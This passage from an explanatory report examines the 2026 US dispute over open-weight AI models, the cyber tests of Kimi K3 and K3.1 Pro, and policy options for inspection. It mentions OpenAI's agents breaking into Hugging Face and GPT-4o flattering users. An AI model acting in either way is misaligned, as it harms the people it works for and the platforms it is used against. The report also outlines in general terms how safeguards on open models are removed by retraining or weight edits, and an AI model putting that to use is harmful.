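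| Number of inspectors | Small teams, such as six people each from METR and Apollo | Anyone with the skill and computing power |
| Freedom to publish | The company can require or request redactions | The developer has no say |
| Risk of misuse | The company keeps the weights, but more people handle its secrets | Anyone can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the weights |

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that invited inspection goes deeper than testing a finished model, which misses harm that occurs while the company is still developing the model or using it internally. Its example is an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, and these are not stored in the weights.

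The same access would help inspectors detect slanted answers. An inspector could have read about GPT-4o's new reward signal before the launch, or could check whether a team at OpenAI had asked for better treatment of advertisers. Access to training data also helped the agents in Anthropic's auditing game find a planted objective. But METR's published assessments concern dangerous behaviour and the pace of research, not commercial or political slant. Of the agreements with OpenAI, Transluce's review of manipulation tests comes closest to covering such slant.

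The case for public inspection is that other people can repeat the work. When Hirundo claimed that political alignment weakened Qwen's code, anyone could download the original model and test it. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's analysis. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI might escape human control, and cannot develop good standards while relying on judgments they cannot examine. The argument also applies to slanted answers, since the planted-behaviour experiments showed how often auditors pursue the wrong explanation. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face also stressed expertise and repeatable tests alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

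Inviting outsiders to inspect a closed model avoids the misuse that follows a public release, but gives attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key to the account it uses for public models, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A breach during an assessment inside a company could be more serious, which is one reason to make inspectors work on the company's own devices.

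The two approaches can also be combined. A company that will not publish its weights could let inspectors keep a reference copy on its premises and compare it with the public service. This would give users of closed models some of the protection that users of open models already have.

In the cases that public inspection left unresolved, the main obstacle is getting the company's permission to look further. An inspector with full access to DeepSeek could read the post-training data behind R1's answers about Taiwan, and perhaps the instructions given to the people who prepared it. But unless a law required that access, DeepSeek would have to grant it, and a company that slants its model's answers on purpose has little reason to do so.

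## The 2026 dispute over restricting open weights

Anyone can study an open-weight model or retrain it for harmful purposes without asking its developer. This became a political dispute in the United States in July 2026, after a Chinese company offered a free download of a model close in capability to the best American ones.

### From Kimi K3 to an open letter

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked the model behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The news rattled investors and led policymakers in Washington to raise the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI, according to Shepard's *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026).

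The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models to prevent a crippling cybersecurity incident and protect the American lead (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). Companies had reason to take this seriously because in June the administration had effectively forced two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market over security concerns.

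The industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which does not mention China or Moonshot. Most of the letter is about competition, cost and customers' control over their own data. On safety, the signers argued that closed models can be breached or misused, or can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They said a broad community can examine open-weight models, find their weaknesses and develop safeguards.

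They also conceded that there are "real and distinct risks". Once a developer publishes weights, it loses control of them, and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and they asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions.

The claim about undetectable failures is more convincing for the causes of failures than for their symptoms. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery and Claude's faulty answers without access to the weights, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could explain them. Outsiders might miss a rarer fault in a closed model, but they might also miss a backdoor in an open-weight one. The signers asked for public investment in shared datasets but did not ask developers to publish the data behind their own models, though outsiders needed such data to explain R1's censorship.

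The first version of the letter had 25 signers, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Mistral. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 by 2 August. The longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes Google, OpenAI and Amazon.

Many of them would gain from wider use of open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Replit, which builds products on other companies' models, wants cheaper ones, and its president told Forlini that Chinese models could put pressure on prices. Together AI, Fireworks and Groq host open models and sell access to them. Perplexity and Nous Research publish retrained versions of Chinese models, and Goodfire sells tools for studying models' internals. OpenAI mainly sells closed models, but Forlini suggests that it may fear government control over which models companies can offer.

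### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign, and critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety concerns to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, replied in an Anthropic post on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

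He argued that banning American businesses from using these models would not stop misuse, because legitimate American businesses are not the ones likely to attack someone with a model. He acknowledged that a ban would protect US AI companies from competition. His greatest concern was that an authoritarian government might build the most powerful models, which it could do whether or not anyone published the weights. He therefore favoured limiting chip sales to China and acting against large-scale distillation of American models.

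To address misuse, he proposed mandatory pre-release testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He added that the testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

Amodei disagreed with the letter's claim that openness favours defenders. He thought it at least as likely that wide access would help attackers more, especially in biology. A capable enough model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. In software, by contrast, a defender can sometimes repair a flaw within days of finding it. Neither side offered data to settle the question, and Amodei wanted it tested case by case.

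His proposal could be stricter in practice than it sounds. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so supporting only models without dangerous capabilities may soon exclude the strongest ones. How strict the proposal would be depends largely on what counts as failing the tests, and on whether a failure would block publication or only require changes.

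### How the misuse argument works

Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain why the usual protections for closed models fail once the weights are public:

1. Anyone who runs the model can switch off the filters around it, because these are separate programs.
2. They can also retrain the model or edit its weights to remove the refusals it learned in post-training. In outside tests, the most resistant models withstood only several hundred steps of harmful retraining, each step being one small adjustment to the weights. Even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.
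3. The developer cannot see what people do with private copies, so it cannot detect misuse or close an abuser's account.
4. The developer cannot recall the model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o's flattering update within days, but it could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month.

The evidence for these four steps is strong, and the companies concede the last of them in their letter. But the steps don't show that a particular release does harm, because the model must also let attackers do something they could not do about as easily with a closed model, an older open one or no AI at all. Most of the serious disagreement is about this added risk.

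Removing refusals has become easier. Hugging Face lists more than 6,000 models whose refusals people have removed with one popular kind of weight edit, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Free software automates the work, which can take a few minutes.

Removing a model's safety refusals relies on the same freedom to edit its weights as removing Chinese censorship. Someone identifies what makes the model refuse and weakens it, whether the refusal protects a government's reputation or the public's safety. A licence could allow people to remove censorship but not safety refusals, but nobody could enforce it on private computers.

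Models without refusals also have legitimate uses. Police can use them to simulate terrorist attacks, and security researchers can use them to study malicious software. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that the company then turned to a Chinese open-weight model. Openness helped the defender in this case, although a closed model with fewer restrictions for approved security teams might have worked as well.

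The clearest documented harm comes from image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic images of child sexual abuse. For text models, the evidence is largely anecdotal. In one case, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack. People have also used closed chatbots to plan violence, so such reports don't show how much the missing safeguards mattered.

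### Evidence that the risk has grown

In July 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, published a report on open weights. It found that they bring more people into AI research, reduce the market power of a few large developers and let users keep their data private. It also warned of risks to national security and public safety. NTIA's *Public Safety* noted that direct access to the weights lets people remove safeguards. The NTIA recommended that the government build its ability to monitor these risks but "refrain from immediately restricting" open weights, as quoted in EA Crux Project's *Open Source Safety*.

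That advice depended on what the monitoring found. Two years later, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3 and published the results four days before its weights were due to be released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at such tasks, reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5.

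Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most successful closed models did so in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, so this result shows only that the model could attack small, poorly protected companies once it had initial access. In a separate test on flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control, but the strongest models did on about 20 of 41 tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

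Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found the model more reliable in long attacks than earlier open models. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on one of the benchmarks the company uses.

In these tests, Kimi K3 added no new ability beyond that of closed models, but it added a good deal to what people could already download and use without supervision. The second comparison matters more for an attacker whom OpenAI or Anthropic would block.

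### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and said it had deliberately limited the model's hacking skills. It said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

The company had noticed that the model became better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. It traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It removed the security material and tasks but kept the ordinary programming tasks. To measure the effect, it tested two versions of the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with up to three attempts at each.

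| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The figures for K3 and DeepSeek come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. K3.1 Pro scored lower than DeepSeek's model, but would have scored higher without the removal. On this measure, the release therefore gave attackers little that they could not already download.

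Moonshot argues that open models help organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. A model that is worse at exploiting flaws is probably also somewhat worse at finding them. Moonshot disclosed this trade-off, so users can find out what the company gave up and why, which they cannot do with R1's answers about Taiwan.

The size of the reduction is uncertain. The four scores correspond exactly to solving 7, 17, 18 and 19 of 21 tasks, so the test probably had 21 tasks or a multiple of that number. If it had 21, the model solved two fewer tasks after the removal. If the two results are treated as independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two thirds of the time. The same gap in scores would be statistically significant only if the test had about 105 tasks or more. The improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro, however,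 is too large to attribute to chance even with 21 tasks.

K3.1 Pro is also K3 with further training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Filtering the later data could not remove what K3 had already learned. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has worked best when developers removed a whole field of knowledge, such as that relevant to biological weapons. They consider it an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities closely tied to useful ones, as hacking is to cybersecurity.

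### What the public weights let others check

Moonshot published the weights in early November on its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page, under its own licence. Outsiders can now test the released model on any benchmark, but they can't check the 90.5% figure because Moonshot did not publish the version that produced it. They also can't see which material Moonshot removed.

Outsiders can check whether the reduction lasts. A research team could retrain the model on public security material and measure how quickly its score rises. If a few hours of training raised the score to that of the unfiltered version, the removal would be a weak safeguard. But the audit would also produce a model that is better at hacking, and an attacker could follow the same procedure to get one.

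The first major outside test did not use this freedom. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compared Kimi with Mythos 5, Anthropic's closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with better defences. On one network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Ten attempts each are too few to rank the models. Neither completed the attack on the hardest network.

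*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the testers ran Kimi through an interface. They could therefore have tested a closed model the same way if its developer had switched off the safeguards, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5.

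These results fit Moonshot's claim that it did not extend the frontier, since closed models had reached this level months earlier. They also show a weakness in Moonshot's rule. Anthropic restricts who can use Mythos 5 and monitors those users, but a developer that stays just behind the closed frontier can follow the rule and still release each new ability without those controls. In July, AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

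### Does inspection justify the risk?

The benefits and risks of a release fall on different people and have no common unit, but a simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a developer could delay publication for *m* months and test the model in the meantime. The delay is worthwhile if:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *m* × *b*

Here *p* is the probability that the release would cause serious harm, *d* is the chance that testing would reveal the danger in time, *L* is the harm beyond what people could do with models they already have, and *b* is the benefit of one month of open access, including inspection. If *p* is 1%, *d* is 50% and the delay is three months, *L* must exceed 600*b*, or 50 years of benefits.

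These numbers are invented, but they help explain why people who worry about hacking and people who worry about pandemics reach different conclusions. Additional hacking might not cause that much harm, while a pandemic easily could. If a similar open model is already available, *L* is small whatever the danger, and the delay achieves little.

Astral Codex Ten opposes a pre-emptive ban for related reasons. It argues that criminals would probably cause limited damage with open models before they caused a catastrophe, and that governments would respond quickly to the limited damage. The median bioterrorist incident it counts killed no one, and AI would presumably double attackers' effectiveness before multiplying it by a thousand. The essay acknowledges that such attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a catastrophe might come without a smaller attack first.

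Its argument has another weakness, which follows from the fourth step of the misuse argument. A ban imposed after the first disaster would stop new releases but not retrieve the model that caused the disaster.

Publishing weights can also reduce some dangers. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* argues that open models speed up AI safety research and make the public more aware of what AI can do. The author worries most about far more powerful future systems escaping human control, so a modest contribution to preventing that could outweigh some deaths from misuse. Someone who thinks such a loss of control is unlikely would weigh this very differently.

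For detecting slanted answers, open weights have a narrower benefit than the letter implies. As with Chinese censorship, outsiders can often find a slant by asking the model questions, and they need the weights mainly to trace where it comes from. Most of that tracing can wait until after release day, and much of it can be done on models that aren't at the frontier.

### Delay, vetted access and smaller models

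In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose stricter conditions for more capable models. Some weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes. Developers could also delay publication or publish only their weaker models.

| Form of release | Inspection that would remain | Inspection that would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed | Everything, once the delay ends | Study of the weights while people are first using the model |
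| Vetted access | Deep study by approved researchers | Repetition by people who can't get approval |
| Weaker models only | Work on methods and on how training slants answers | Claims about the strongest model itself |

Of the possible restrictions, delaying the release of weights would limit outside detection the least. If DeepSeek had published R1's weights three months after its app, users would still have noticed the censorship at once, but researchers would have had to wait until then to show that it wasn't just a filter. A long delay would do more harm, because developers replace their models often and an audit might appear after most users had switched to a newer one.

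Moonshot already releases its models in two stages. It offered Kimi K3 through its own service 11 days before the weights were due, and K3.1 Pro about 12 days before. That was long enough for a preliminary government test of K3, but the British results for K3.1 Pro appeared more than a month after the weights. A delay would be useful only if it lasted until the testers had finished and the developer was willing to change its plans.

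OpenAI came closer to this in 2025. It postponed gpt-oss for further safety tests and trained the model to perform malicious tasks, to see what an attacker could do with it. It concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. But OpenAI set its own standard, and Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

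Vetted access would preserve most white-box research and greatly reduce the number of people who could remove the safeguards, as long as nobody leaked the weights. Its main drawback is that researchers would be less independent, like the inspectors whom closed developers invite, so someone other than the developer would have to choose the researchers. Even well-meaning gatekeepers can admit too narrow a range of researchers. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get special access to closed models than those who study defence.

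Releasing only weaker models would be enough for much of the existing research, which uses models far smaller than the largest releases. But a small model can behave very differently from a large one by the same developer. In Naseh and colleagues' tests, R1's distilled versions showed almost none of its censorship, so an auditor who had only those versions could have wrongly concluded that DeepSeek did not censor its models.

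Most of the benefit would remain if independently chosen auditors got immediate access, the weights were published after the tests, and only models that add a serious danger were permanently restricted. Getting every capable developer to accept this would be difficult. Ion Stoica of the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that American restrictions could stop capable models from spreading, and asked Hall, "What's the alternative?" Once a Chinese company has published its weights, keeping American auditors away from them would lose the benefit without removing the risk.

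### The EU's exemption for open models

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) compared the EU, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. The EU's AI Act does give open models special treatment.

Article 53 normally requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open models are exempt from the first two requirements. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model.

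Under the exemption, public weights partly substitute for documents. According to the Act's preamble, the summary remains compulsory because an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data. Outsiders may learn from the summary which large datasets a developer used, but not what the individual examples contain.

Models that pose a "systemic risk" lose the exemption. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. For a standard model, a common estimate is:

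training calculations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

Training the larger Olmo 3, with 32 billion weights and about 6 trillion tokens, took roughly 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, well below the limit. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers above the limit must evaluate their models, including with adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These rules don't prohibit publishing the weights, but developers have to consider what people could do with them.

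A model can be free to download without meeting the Act's definition of open, because the licence also matters. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under restrictive terms, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

### US policy in December 2026

The United States had not imposed a ban by early December 2026. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, an American platform, and on 9 December Martin still described it as a model that anyone can download. In July the administration was close to finishing a process for developers to submit their most advanced models for review before release, but Forlini reported that submission would technically be voluntary. Axios reported that the administration had also considered sanctions against Chinese companies accused of copying American models through distillation.

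A ban would be more enforceable than its critics suggest. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* points out that most companies get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to US law. Outlawing models that fail a safety assessment would push their distribution into illegal channels and deter ordinary businesses from using them. It would do less to stop attackers, who would still have their copies, or to control servers abroad, for which the article recommends cooperation with China.

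China could also impose restrictions. In October 2026 it proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for discovering software flaws, AsiaOne reported. The draft was still open for comment. If the final rules treat published weights as an export, Chinese developers may have to remove more than Moonshot did, or stop publishing their strongest models.
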